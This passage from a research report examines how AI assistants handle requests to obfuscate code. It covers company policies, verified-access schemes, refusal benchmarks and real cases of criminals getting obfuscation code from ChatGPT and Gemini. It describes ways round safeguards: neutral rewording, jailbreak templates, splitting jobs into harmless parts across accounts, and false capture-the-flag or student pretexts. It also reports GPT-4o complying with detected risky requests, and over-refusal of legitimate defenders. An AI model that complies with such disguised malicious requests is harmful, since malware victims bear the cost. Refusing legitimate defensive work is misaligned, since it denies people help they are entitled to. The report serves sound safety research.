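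Debugging is listed as benign for ordinary software and prohibited for malware, so a classifier has to identify the code's purpose before applying the rule. Obfuscation is not listed as benign for ordinary software.

Anthropic also distinguishes between analysing obfuscated malware, which it treats as benign, and obfuscating malware, which it prohibits. OpenAI's exception applies the same rule to analysing and encoding a user's content. Anthropic's distinction fits malware better, because analysis mostly helps defenders.

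### Protecting commercial code

Anthropic does not list protecting one's own commercial code in any of the four categories, or among the activities it places outside these classifiers' scope, such as game cheating and web scraping.

The entry under "defense evasion" is the single word "obfuscation", with no exception for a program's owner. The heading suggests that Anthropic was thinking of attackers who hide from security software, in which case the classifiers should allow a request from a developer who wants to stop rivals copying an app. But a classifier may have only the developer's word that the code is commercial.

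Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin", so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 obfuscation requests, of which 990 are for ordinary products and ten are for malware. It might stop seven of the malware requests and block 20 ordinary ones with a narrow margin, or stop nine and block 200 with a wide one. The wide margin would block 90 more ordinary requests for each additional malware request it stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the attacker would have gained, which may be very little if a free obfuscator would have worked as well.

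Anthropic states in its Usage Policy that a block does not by itself mean a developer has violated the policy. This is fair to developers, but it also makes the policy a poor guide to what the model will help with.

Anthropic could reduce these false alarms with a narrower entry. Google's rules for Chrome extensions, described in the first section, allow minification and forbid obfuscation, so the decision depends on the code rather than the developer's stated purpose. A similar distinction would at least keep the classifiers from flagging routine web development. It wouldn't help the makers of games or banking apps, who want code that is hard to read.

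In the same post, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards. The rating depends partly on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. A jailbreak that adds nothing to those tools gets the lowest rating, whatever else it can do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have scored highly, but the same result today would add nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw.

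By this measure, a jailbreak that only got Fable 5 to rename variables would probably receive the lowest rating too. OpenAI's argument about other tools therefore carries weight in Anthropic's scale but not in its list of prohibited uses. The two are compatible because the list sets what a classifier should stop before anyone has seen the answer, while people use the scale to decide how urgently to fix a failure once they know what the model produced.

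The list may not describe Anthropic's current models. Anthropic wrote it for Fable 5, warned that the classifiers might change in response to feedback, and did not commit to treating obfuscation the same way in later models such as Fable 5.2. The list is good evidence of what Anthropic wanted to block in mid-2026, but weaker evidence of what its classifiers block now.

### Verified access for security professionals

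Some people have good reasons to obfuscate real malware. Tran and colleagues, for example, needed rewritten malware to train their detectors, and commercial models rejected some of their prompts. OpenAI described a similar case in 2024: a security company might want a model to write phishing emails for training a filter. A classifier that reads only the request can't distinguish such a company from a criminal who claims to be one.

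Both OpenAI and Anthropic now address this by checking who the user is. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its scheme for security professionals from one level of access to three. The details in the table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, building detection tools | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
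| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, imitating attackers, developing offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their business registration details. The higher tiers require much more. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation, and Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

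Anthropic does not mention obfuscation in its description of the tiers. Red Team Access seems the closest fit, since people who imitate attackers have to disguise their tools too. A team that needs disguised samples to train a detector might argue that its work is defensive and belongs in the lowest tier. Anthropic names some activities that it forbids in every tier, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Obfuscation is not among them, but Anthropic also forbids any request with a stated malicious intent.

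Defense Access is less useful to an ordinary software company, because it is for people who regularly do security work. A developer who wants to hide a licence check may not qualify. The programme covers Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but does not list Fable, so approval might not remove a block in Fable. Using a conventional obfuscator is likely to be quicker for such a developer than applying for access.

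Even work that Anthropic considers benign can require verification. Anthropic classed malware reverse engineering as benign for Fable 5, but an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis, and advised professionals to apply if this happened. The same page said Anthropic might turn down an organisation for reasons including difficulty confirming its identity and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies, which might pass the capabilities on or use them for other purposes.

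An approved security firm also needs separate permission to use Claude in a service for its customers. In a managed service, the customers may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. This prevents the firm from reselling access to people whom Anthropic has not checked.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced two tiers for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to its *Changelog*. OpenAI recommends Blue, which gives access to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, for most defensive work. The same announcement covered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that refuses far fewer requests from security researchers, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

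Access to Daybreak depends on identity checks, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal declarations, according to The Next Web. Since September 2026 every individual account has also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes the account harder to take over. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, both of misuse by people and of misbehaviour by the models themselves.

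Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's models may not question a user's intentions when deciding whether to refuse a request, but through Daybreak, OpenAI can examine an applicant's purpose before granting access. Neither company's scheme can prove that a particular piece of code is harmless. A verified professional could still misuse the model, so both companies keep monitoring people after approving them.

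### Models that anyone can run

A developer can check users' identities and monitor their requests only while it controls access to the model. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, intended for teams that want to customise models and use their own equipment. Anyone can download and run them.

OpenAI backs up the transformation exception with precautions outside the model, such as blocking requests and monitoring for unusual activity. These precautions don't apply when a user runs the model on a private computer, because OpenAI can't watch the user's account or put a classifier between the user and the model. The model's refusal training remains, but users can weaken it with further training.

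*LLMalMorph* showed with Codestral that open models, which anyone can download, can already do some of this work, though not reliably. Rules for hosted assistants can therefore limit obfuscation most where the strongest hosted models are clearly better than both free tools and open models.

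## Do assistants refuse when the request is presented as harmless?

Benign framing means presenting a request as ordinary or authorised work, whatever its real purpose. The user need only add a sentence or two, or leave out the incriminating words. Whether this works against a hosted assistant depends on what other evidence is available to the safeguards, and requests to obfuscate code differ widely in how much of it they contain.

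### Four kinds of request

A user might paste in a readable script that collects saved passwords and sends them to a server, and ask for a version that antivirus products will miss. An assistant can see the harm in the code and the intent in the request. The user could leave out the mention of antivirus products and call the script a commercial product, but it would still steal passwords, so this kind of request is the hardest to present as harmless.

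Other code reveals very little about its purpose, like the encrypting fragment in the previous section that could belong to a backup program. Code that is already obfuscated may also be hard to read. Current models can often undo the obfuscation, but this doesn't clarify the purpose of an ambiguous fragment. The assistant then has little evidence in the conversation beyond the user's stated purpose, which could be false.

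A user may also ask for a general obfuscation tool without pasting in any code. The assistant then has no payload to examine, and the finished tool will work as well on a password stealer as on a casino game. The requested features can still suggest the user's purpose. Someone who wants smaller files and shorter names is probably protecting a product, but a request for output that a particular antivirus product will miss is more suspicious. Once the tool is built, the user can run it privately, where no refusal or classifier applies.

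Finally, a user can divide a job into parts that look harmless. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program for Hortea and colleagues that finds files, encrypts them and sends them to a server. Ordinary backup software does all three. If a user asks for each part in a separate conversation, none of the requests may look suspicious. Account monitoring could connect the requests, unless the user spreads them over several accounts or several companies' assistants.

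| Request | Evidence from the code | Evidence from the stated purpose | Evidence from account history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide readable malware | Strong | Adds little | Shows whether the user has done this before |
| Obfuscate code that is unclear or already hidden | Weak | Most of what the conversation offers, but unverified | May include the rest of the program |
| Write a general obfuscation tool | None | The requested features and the user's explanation | May show what the user wants to hide |
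| Help with one harmless-looking part of a larger job | Covers only that part | Weak, because the part needs no excuse | Strongest available evidence |

Account history is normally available only to the company's monitoring systems, not to the assistant.

### How many flags would be right?

Malicious requests are probably a small share of all requests to obfuscate code, so even an accurate filter would mostly flag harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, an assistant receives 100,000 obfuscation requests, of which 500 are malicious. Its filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 450 malicious requests and 4,975 harmless ones.

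The filter flags 450 of the 500 malicious requests and 4,975 of the 99,500 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of its 5,425 flags are correct. To make half the flags correct without catching fewer malicious requests, the company would have to cut the share of legitimate requests it flags from 5% to about 0.45%.

The filter performs worse when malicious requests are presented as harmless. If attackers reword their requests so that the filter catches only 30% of them, it flags 150 malicious requests and the same 4,975 legitimate ones, and the share of flags that are correct falls to about 3%. A stricter filter would involve the same trade-off as Anthropic's safety margin.

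A second check that uses different evidence could help more. Suppose the company reviews the account history behind each of the original 5,425 flags, and the review keeps 90% of the correct flags and clears 90% of the wrong ones. That leaves 405 malicious requests and about 498 legitimate ones, so about 45% of the remaining flags are correct. The review helps only if the history contains evidence that the request did not, so it would not help with new accounts, which have no history.

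An 8% success rate may be acceptable if a flag only leads to a closer look, but it is much harder to defend if every flag blocks the user.

### Requests in neutral wording

Researchers have tested benign framing mostly on requests to write malware. *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) put 473 prompts to 11 models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-3.5 and several small open models, and used ChatGPT-4 to label each response as a refusal, a harmful answer or unclear. In a sample of 269 responses that people also labelled, ChatGPT-4 correctly labelled all 60 refusals but also labelled five other responses as refusals, so the study's refusal rates are probably slightly too high.

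On average, the models refused 60.80% of the 80 prompts that named the kind of malware or attack, and 28.43% of the 102 prompts that described what the program should do without incriminating words. ChatGPT-4 refused 75% of the first set and 35% of the second. The prompts in the two sets aren't matched pairs, so part of the gap may come from differences in the programs requested.

Chen and colleagues also combined neutral requests with ready-made jailbreak templates from a public website. The average refusal rate rose to 36.18%, so adding a jailbreak template can evidently make a request more likely to be refused than neutral wording alone. ChatGPT-3.5, which most of the templates were written for, refused only 4% of these prompts, but ChatGPT-4 refused 56%.

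MalwareBench, a larger test set from June 2025, allows a fairer comparison because it uses the same requests throughout. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 320 requests for malicious programs and rewrote each in 11 ways, for a total of 3,520 prompts. They tested 29 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Refusals scored 0. Other responses scored from 1, for an irrelevant answer, to 4, for well-developed code that did what the user asked.

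Replacing the most incriminating words with harmless ones was the most effective of the 11 methods. The models refused 31.92% of these prompts, the lowest rate for any method, and the average score of 2.25 was the highest. Methods that used ciphers or invented scenarios were less effective. The models refused 66.70% of requests that described the malware in detail and 47.49% of vague ones, probably because the details gave them more evidence of harm.

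The overall refusal rate in MalwareBench is much less certain. The paper's abstract reports a fall from 60.93% for the original requests to 39.92% for the rewritten ones, but its main results table gives an average of 49.65% for the rewritten prompts. The rate also depends heavily on which model scores the responses. The three models used for scoring gave average refusal rates of 40.68%, 45.05% and 63.20%. GPT-4o, which gave the middle figure, agreed most closely with three human experts on a sample of 300 responses.

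However, neutral wording does not always make assistants more likely to comply. In *Exploring the Cybercrime Potential of LLMs*, Çetin, Birinci and colleagues compared direct and neutral requests for a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. In the first week of August 2024, they tested six direct prompts and five that avoided suspicious terms and described a plausible work situation. They gave each prompt to each system ten times, and two people assessed the responses.

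| System | Complied with direct requests | Complied with neutral requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, programming interface | 55% | 98% |
| GPT-4o, website | 85% | 100% |
| Gemini, programming interface | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini, website | 62% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 98% | 100% |
| All | 67% | 75% |

Neutral wording had a large effect on GPT-4o through the programming interface, but Gemini complied slightly less often with it through its website. Two of the systems almost never refused even without neutral wording, so it could barely reduce their refusals. Gemini never produced a keylogger through its programming interface and returned only an error in at least one scenario, so a filter outside the model may explain the lack of keyloggers. The 660 responses came from only 11 prompts, so one unusual prompt could have shifted the averages noticeably.

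GPT-4o complied with 98% of neutral requests made through the programming interface, but gave an ethical or legal warning in 96% of its responses. It had apparently detected the risk and helped anyway. The neutral wording made more difference for phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords. Overall compliance with those requests rose from 68% to 97%. An email is easier to pass off as ordinary office work than a keylogger. Obfuscating code is also ordinary work when the code belongs to a commercial product.

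### When the user supplies the code

In the tests closest to a real obfuscation request, the user pastes in malicious code. In *RMCBench*, 91 prompts gave the models a complete malicious program and asked them to translate it into another programming language. The models refused 7.29% of these on average. ChatGPT-4 refused four of the 91 and ChatGPT-3.5 refused none. Another 100 prompts asked the models to fill in a missing part of a malicious program, and they refused 15.36% of these.

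Translation resembles obfuscation because it changes a working program's form but keeps its behaviour. A signature taken from the original text would be unlikely to match the translation. The prompts in *RMCBench* gave no cover story and the models could read the code, so they had strong evidence of harm. They still refused much less often than when asked for malware in natural language. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may pay less attention to harm when the input is code.

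The low rate for translation also fits the original version of OpenAI's transformation exception. But nine of the 11 models came from other developers, so that exception can't fully explain the rate. Nobody ran the translated programs, so the figures measure how often the models tried to help, not how often the result worked.

Later studies of coding agents differ on whether agents are less likely to refuse a malicious request when it comes with code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 sets of prompts for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code. One of them, JAWS-Bench (2025), gave agents partly written malicious projects to finish. Attacks succeeded in about 71% of attempts with single-file projects and 75% with larger ones. Agents given only a text request in an empty workspace accepted 61% of requests. In RedCode (2024),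 by contrast, agents rejected risky instructions more often when they were written as code than in ordinary language. RedCode included many operations on files and system settings, whose effects may be easier to recognise in code.

Only one small case study directly tests a 2026 model on code whose purpose is hidden. In it, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help with readable functions that worked like malware. When Guzmán Lorenzo obfuscated the malware, the model treated the task as a forensic investigation and recovered the code in full. When a file was only partly obfuscated and contained realistic malware, the model classified the whole file as malicious and refused to read further.

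Anthropic wants its models to recover malware for analysis, so the reversal is not necessarily a failure. But it shows that a model can respond differently to the same payload when the code is harder to read. The task was to undo obfuscation, and the result might not hold for a request to add another layer.

### Tests that ask for evasion

Meta's CyberSecEval tests come closest to isolating obfuscation. The first version, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), contained 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, split evenly among ten categories from a public catalogue of attackers' methods. One category was evasion, which covers ways for attackers to hide on systems they have broken into. The Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI models in the test complied least often with requests for help with evasion and execution (getting the attacker's code to run).

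*CyberSecEval 2* (2024) tested newer models and found that average compliance across all ten categories had fallen from 52% to 28%. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) found that Meta's Llama 3 models refused explicit requests about as often as their competitors. The Llama 3 models often complied, especially with less serious requests such as scanning a network, but adding a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, reduced the risk substantially.

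These results are mildly reassuring about people who openly ask for help hiding an attack. But evasion includes much more than obfuscation, such as deleting logs or disabling security software, and a model could refuse those requests but still agree to obfuscate code. The tests also provide little evidence about how models respond to someone who doesn't mention the attack and asks only for meaningless variable names.

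None of the 13 prompt sets that Young and Moody reviewed is about code obfuscation. MOCHA (2025) comes closest because polymorphic viruses are one of its 13 kinds of malware, but its prompts ask models to write malware, not to disguise a program the user already has. Lazo, Jelodar and Razavi-Far (2026), in *LLM Security and Safety*, use "obfuscation" differently, to mean disguising the wording of a prompt, and their January study used the disguised prompts to obtain malware.

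Tests of malware writing show that wording changes refusal rates, and there is no obvious reason for obfuscation requests to be different. A model that writes a keylogger for a stranger would probably also rename the variables in one, since renaming gives the attacker less help.

A model asked to write ransomware can base its refusal on the description of the program, but a request to obfuscate a code fragment need not describe the program at all. Refusal rates for malware writing therefore probably overstate how often the same models would refuse a well-disguised obfuscation request, though it is unknown by how much.

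Comparing refusal rates between tests is risky too. Young and Moody argue that the 13 sets measure different things under the same name, because they differ in their requests, wording and scoring. None of the sets comes with a standard measure of agreement between independent judges on what counts as a refusal. In an unpublished test by the same researchers, 13 models specialised in coding refused nearly all requests to explain harmful topics but fewer requests for the matching code, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. The average refusal rate in a test that mixes both kinds of request can therefore depend heavily on the proportion of each.

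### Jobs split into harmless parts

MOCHA also tests what happens when a user spreads a malicious goal over several harmless-looking requests in one conversation. The test covered 20 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Young and Moody report that the largest resulting drop in refusal rate was 54.1 percentage points, for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

All the parts were in the same conversation, so a model could in principle have connected them, which would be impossible across separate conversations. Training may help in the easier, single-conversation case. Training models on MOCHA's examples raised refusals by up to 32.4% on other test sets without lowering the models' scores on ordinary programming tasks.

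An obfuscation job is easy to split into separate requests because most of the techniques are independent. A user can ask for a function that decodes a list of numbers in one conversation and a script that renames variables in another. Both are common programming exercises, and neither request has to include the malware.

### How newer models respond

Most of these tests used models from 2022 to 2025, and developers have changed their models and filters since then. Results from newer models are scarce.

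The newest benchmark, *CyberDualEval* (2026), appeared in November. It penalizes models both for helping with risky requests and for refusing legitimate defensive ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. Its requests concern security analysis, demonstrations of vulnerabilities and exploits, so it doesn't cover obfuscation either.

Safety filters can also interrupt work unrelated to an attack. *Permission Denied* (August 2026) gave coding agents 89 benchmark tasks under different security policies. The model providers' safeguards intervened in 98 attempts and ended 73 of them. Fifty-one of those 73 were failed attempts at tasks that an agent could have completed within the policy, so they might have succeeded without the intervention.

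All 98 interventions occurred on 16 tasks, and four tasks accounted for nearly half of them. Three of these involved a hidden secret, a web filter and breaking a cipher, but the fourth was a protein-assembly task. Claude Opus 5 had the most interventions that ended an attempt, and its refusal message referred users to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Interventions did not become more common as the security policy became stricter. The task apparently mattered more than the rules the agent was working under.

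### Refusing the defenders

Over-refusal is declining or blocking a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. The most detailed measurements for security work come from Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study led by the company Scale AI. They collected 2,390 prompts from a national competition in which American students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%.

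Refusals were most common for requests that dealt directly with attacks or weaknesses. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems against attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and none of those about analysing logs.

Wording also mattered. Assistants refused 30.5% of prompts containing at least one of 11 attack-related terms, compared with 11.2% of the rest. The terms include "obfuscate", "evasion", "exploit" and "payload", and Campbell and colleagues report a single rate for all 11. A developer who asks an assistant to "obfuscate" a commercial app may therefore raise the chance of refusal by using that word.

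The models seem to respond to a prompt's overall resemblance to harmful requests, not just to the listed terms, so they can refuse an innocent request that contains none of those terms. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, a classifier that used only the listed terms and any claims of authorisation would pick the refused one about 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. One that used embeddings, the numerical summaries of meaning described earlier, would pick it about 83% of the time.

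Claims of authorisation made refusals more likely, which is presumably the opposite of what the students wanted. The refusal rate was 21.8% for prompts that mentioned the competition or a defensive role, and 11.6% for the others. When the researchers removed these claims and left the technical request unchanged, the refusal rate for the first group fell to 13.7%. The highest rate, 50%, was for prompts that combined a claim of authorisation with an attack-related term.

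Leaving out suspicious words made models more helpful in *RMCBench* and MalwareBench, but telling a model that the work was authorised made it less helpful in the competition. ASTRA (2025), a red-teaming project, nevertheless had success with professional pretexts. Young and Moody report that more than half of its attacks worked against systems for writing secure code. ASTRA was designed to find weaknesses, whereas the students were writing quickly under attack, so the difference may be that a well-chosen pretext is more effective than a hurried one.

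The competition figures probably overstate how often assistants refuse. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching responses for stock phrases such as apologies and warnings, so a response that helped but warned against misuse could have counted as a refusal. In a check on 200 responses, this method classed 50% as refusals, while human judges classed 35% as refusals. The overall rates also imply that fewer than 150 of the 2,390 prompts claimed authorisation, so the 50% refusal rate for those prompts comes from a small sample.

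Not every refusal was clearly a mistake. One rejected prompt asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student had a legitimate reason, but an assistant had no way to check it, and the same tool could help someone break into accounts. All three models also date from 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since introduced separate access for verified professionals.

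### Should purpose or content decide?

Campbell and colleagues conclude that models should reason about users' intent and permission instead of reacting to language that resembles an attack. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) largely disagree in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They argue that attackers can hide their intent, so an assistant can't reliably infer it from a request and should decide based on the technical content.

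The main example is a request to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, copy the files and erase the record of the activity. Three leading models refused when the request began with an openly malicious statement but complied when it began differently, although the actions were identical. They complied without any elaborate deception, even though the content alone was a good reason for suspicion. The same models refused another user who wanted to decode obfuscated JavaScript and collect posts from a website, which would probably have done less harm.

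Linder and colleagues propose judging each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the assistant would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would provide
- how much the answer could improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users make such requests

They let each company decide how to weigh these properties. Their strictest example policy allows a request only if the potential harm is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. They accept that this would block many legitimate requests. It would also block requests far outside security work, since they rate converting a folder of images as having negligible defensive benefit. A casino-game company's request to hide its code might fail the same test.

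Judging a request by its content works well when the malware is readable. A script that steals passwords is harmful even if the user calls it a licence check, so the benign framing would not help the user. The expertise property also allows for OpenAI's argument that a free tool can rename variables just as easily.

Whether an assistant refuses to rewrite an ambiguous code fragment depends on which possible use the company has in mind. Linder and colleagues suggest considering several attacks that an answer could support, then taking either the average harm or the worst. The worst use of a hidden encryption routine is ransomware, so a company that always assumed the worst would also have to refuse the makers of backup software. More than half of the apps in Google's store are obfuscated, so legitimate requests are probably common, which is a reason to answer. Experts disagreed about some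 ratings, including how much skill one well-known way of extracting passwords requires.

Ignoring a user's stated purpose altogether would discard useful evidence. People rarely claim to be criminals when they aren't, so an admission of harmful intent deserves weight, and OpenAI's rules require its models to refuse in that case. A claim of good intent is much weaker evidence because an attacker can easily make one too.

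A claim of authorisation can even be a sign of risk. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of malicious users claim authorisation, compared with 10% of legitimate users, most of whom see no need to explain themselves. The claims then come from 300 malicious and 9,950 legitimate users, so a request that includes one has about a 2.9% chance of being malicious, compared with 0.5% for all requests. A model that had learned this pattern would have some reason to be more suspicious of users who claim authorisation, but about 97% of them would be telling the truth.

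The two sides disagree less about evidence that a user can't just type into the chat. Campbell and colleagues point out that real security teams have explicit permissions that others can check, and Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified users more permissive access. Verification helps most with ambiguous code and general tools, where neither the content nor an unverified explanation gives much evidence of whether a request is harmless.

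Neither approach addresses a job split into harmless parts. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their framework evaluates one prompt at a time and that attackers can keep each part's contribution low. They recommend adding controls that work across conversations, but expect these to detect only some split attacks.

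## What help with obfuscation have criminals obtained from assistants?

Criminals have obtained obfuscation code from at least one leading assistant, mostly by asking for parts of a program that each looked harmless on their own. The evidence comes from accounts banned by AI companies, malware analyzed by researchers, and chat logs that attackers left exposed online. It shows what real attackers asked for more clearly than what they did with the answers.

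### A malware developer on ChatGPT

The fullest description is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025). OpenAI banned several ChatGPT accounts that it believes belonged to one Russian-speaking operator. It linked the accounts to criminal groups because it saw the account holders post evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. The operator was developing password-stealing programs and a remote-access trojan, which poses as harmless software and gives an attacker control of the computer.

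ChatGPT refused an operator's direct requests for malicious content, including exploits and a keylogger, so the operator asked for components instead. ChatGPT supplied code for running a program directly in memory, reading passwords saved in a browser and sending files out through Telegram. It also supplied code for obfuscation and what OpenAI calls "crypter" patterns, such as padding a program with junk instructions. OpenAI thinks the operator probably assembled these parts into malware elsewhere.

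OpenAI describes the obfuscation code as "not inherently malicious" unless somebody uses it maliciously outside ChatGPT. This is reasonable for junk instructions, which do nothing by themselves. But OpenAI also classifies this part of the work as detection evasion, and says the techniques were probably designed to hide payloads from antivirus software. The operator also used ChatGPT to work on code that has fewer innocent uses than junk instructions, including code for bypassing Windows security warnings and for replacing text that a victim has copied, which thieves can use to redirect cryptocurrency payments.

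According to OpenAI, its models refused requests that were clearly malicious and "lacked any legitimate application". Under that standard, an attacker could still get a lot of help by asking for one component at a time.

OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour because many requests, including requests to modify code, fall into a "gray zone" and could come from either an attacker or an ordinary user. The operator used a small number of accounts and returned to the same code across conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development. Some requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were for chores such as generating passwords in bulk.

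Monitoring led to a ban in this case, but only after ChatGPT had supplied working code. OpenAI gave other companies technical details that could help them recognise the activity. It could not verify what the operator did outside ChatGPT, so its account does not show whether the obfuscated code reached a victim. OpenAI found no evidence that the models had given the operator capabilities unavailable from public sources.

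### Other accounts that OpenAI banned

OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (June 2025) describes another Russian-speaking malware developer, who took more trouble to avoid monitoring. The developer signed up with temporary email addresses and abandoned each account after one conversation about one small improvement, so no account's history contained more than a fragment of the project. OpenAI still connected the accounts, though it doesn't explain how.

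The ScopeCreep developer used ChatGPT to debug network code and to work on commands that would make Windows' built-in antivirus software ignore chosen files. OpenAI mentions no refusals. The commands would help malware evade detection, but they don't obfuscate its code. To obfuscate the malware, the developer used a version of Themida, the commercial packer discussed earlier. OpenAI does not say that ChatGPT helped with the packing.

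The developer hid the malware in a fake copy of a popular aiming aid for video games. OpenAI thinks the malware was probably in circulation, since samples had appeared on VirusTotal, but saw no sign that it had spread widely. The website hosting the fake copy removed it after OpenAI got in touch.

The October report also covers a group of Chinese-language accounts whose users asked for simple obfuscation, including renaming functions and hiding text. The accounts overlapped with hacking groups known for phishing, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities. OpenAI judged the users competent but unsophisticated. For example, the users discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's communications but used a single fixed key.

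Users of a third group of accounts, who wrote in Korean, experimented with obfuscating web pages while working on convincing fake login pages. Their activity resembled a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced that campaign's malware. In both cases OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT had not given the users new offensive abilities.

### Malware that asks a model to rewrite it

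Malware can also send requests directly to an assistant. In June 2025, Google's security researchers found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to do this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes it as a dropper, a program that installs other malware. PROMPTFLUX contains a key for accessing Gemini over the internet and periodically requests code that will evade antivirus software. One version instructs Gemini every hour to rewrite the whole program so that each new copy can request the next.

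Unlike the metamorphic viruses described in the second section, PROMPTFLUX relies on an outside model to rewrite its code, so it needs a connection to Google and a key that Google can cancel. It always calls the latest version of its chosen Gemini model. Google points out that this keeps the malware working when older versions are retired. It also exposes the malware to any safeguards Google has added since.

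Reliability would also be a problem, because one faulty rewrite could stop the malware from working. Suppose each rewrite has a 95% chance of working and the malware can't test the new copy or return to an earlier one. After 24 hourly rewrites, about 29% of infected computers would still have a working copy. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of working, about 79% would.

Google found that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. In some samples, its author had switched off the function that replaces the program with a new version. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware and used what it had learned to strengthen Gemini's classifiers and refusal training. Google does not report that any of Gemini's rewrites worked, so PROMPTFLUX is stronger evidence that its author wanted help with obfuscation than that Gemini provided it.

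A related program, HONESTCUE, made requests that were much harder to refuse. According to the February 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, it prompted Gemini for short programs that download a file and run it, as many ordinary installers do. HONESTCUE then ran the code in memory without saving it to disk. A scanner that examined HONESTCUE beforehand would not find the downloading code, because Gemini had not generated it yet. Google acknowledges that the request is not malicious in itself and is unlikely to seem malicious to anyone who doesn't know the context. Google suspects that one person or a small group was still testing the idea.

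Google's November 2025 list included PromptLock, experimental ransomware that uses a language model to write its scripts. Researchers at New York University built it as a demonstration, and ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

### Decoy code in attacks on Ukraine

By May 2026, Google had found model-written obfuscation in malware that attackers were using against Ukrainian organisations. That month's edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* links the attackers to Russia and names two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. Both contain large amounts of decoy code, a form of the dead code described in the second section. LONGSTREAM downloads other malware, but much of its code is for unrelated administrative tasks. It contains 32 checks for whether the computer is on daylight saving time, apparently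 to make the program look like routine office software.

CANFAIL's decoy code comes with comments explaining that the program doesn't use it. Google concludes that the author probably asked a model for filler code and left its explanations in. The comments show analysts which code to ignore, which makes the obfuscation less effective.

These are the clearest cases of model-written obfuscation in real attacks. Google does not say which model wrote the decoys, whether they got the malware past any scanner, or how much damage the attacks did. The malware's developers might have used a hosted assistant or run a model on their own computers, so the two programs provide no evidence about any particular company's safeguards.

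Attackers can also ask a model for advice about conventional tools. In August 2025 APT41, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, asked Gemini for help with obfuscation using two publicly available libraries. Google doesn't report Gemini's answers. Such advice could be more useful to an attacker than having the model rewrite the code, because an established obfuscator is less likely to break the program.

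### Claims of permission

Google also saw attackers get help by giving innocent reasons for their requests. One user with links to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the user had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The user then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which players attack systems set up for the purpose, and Gemini gave useful advice. The user later used the same excuse for other requests. An Iranian group posed as students working on a final project or a paper.

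The Iranian group also exposed its encryption key and the address of the server controlling its malware by pasting a script that contained them into the assistant. The disclosure helped Google disrupt the campaign. Anyone who gives a hosted assistant readable malware to obfuscate takes a similar risk, because the assistant's provider may keep and examine the original.

In August 2026, Cisco Talos published evidence from attackers' prompt logs, which are records of a user's requests to an assistant. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini can leave these logs on the computer where they run. Talos collected logs that attackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

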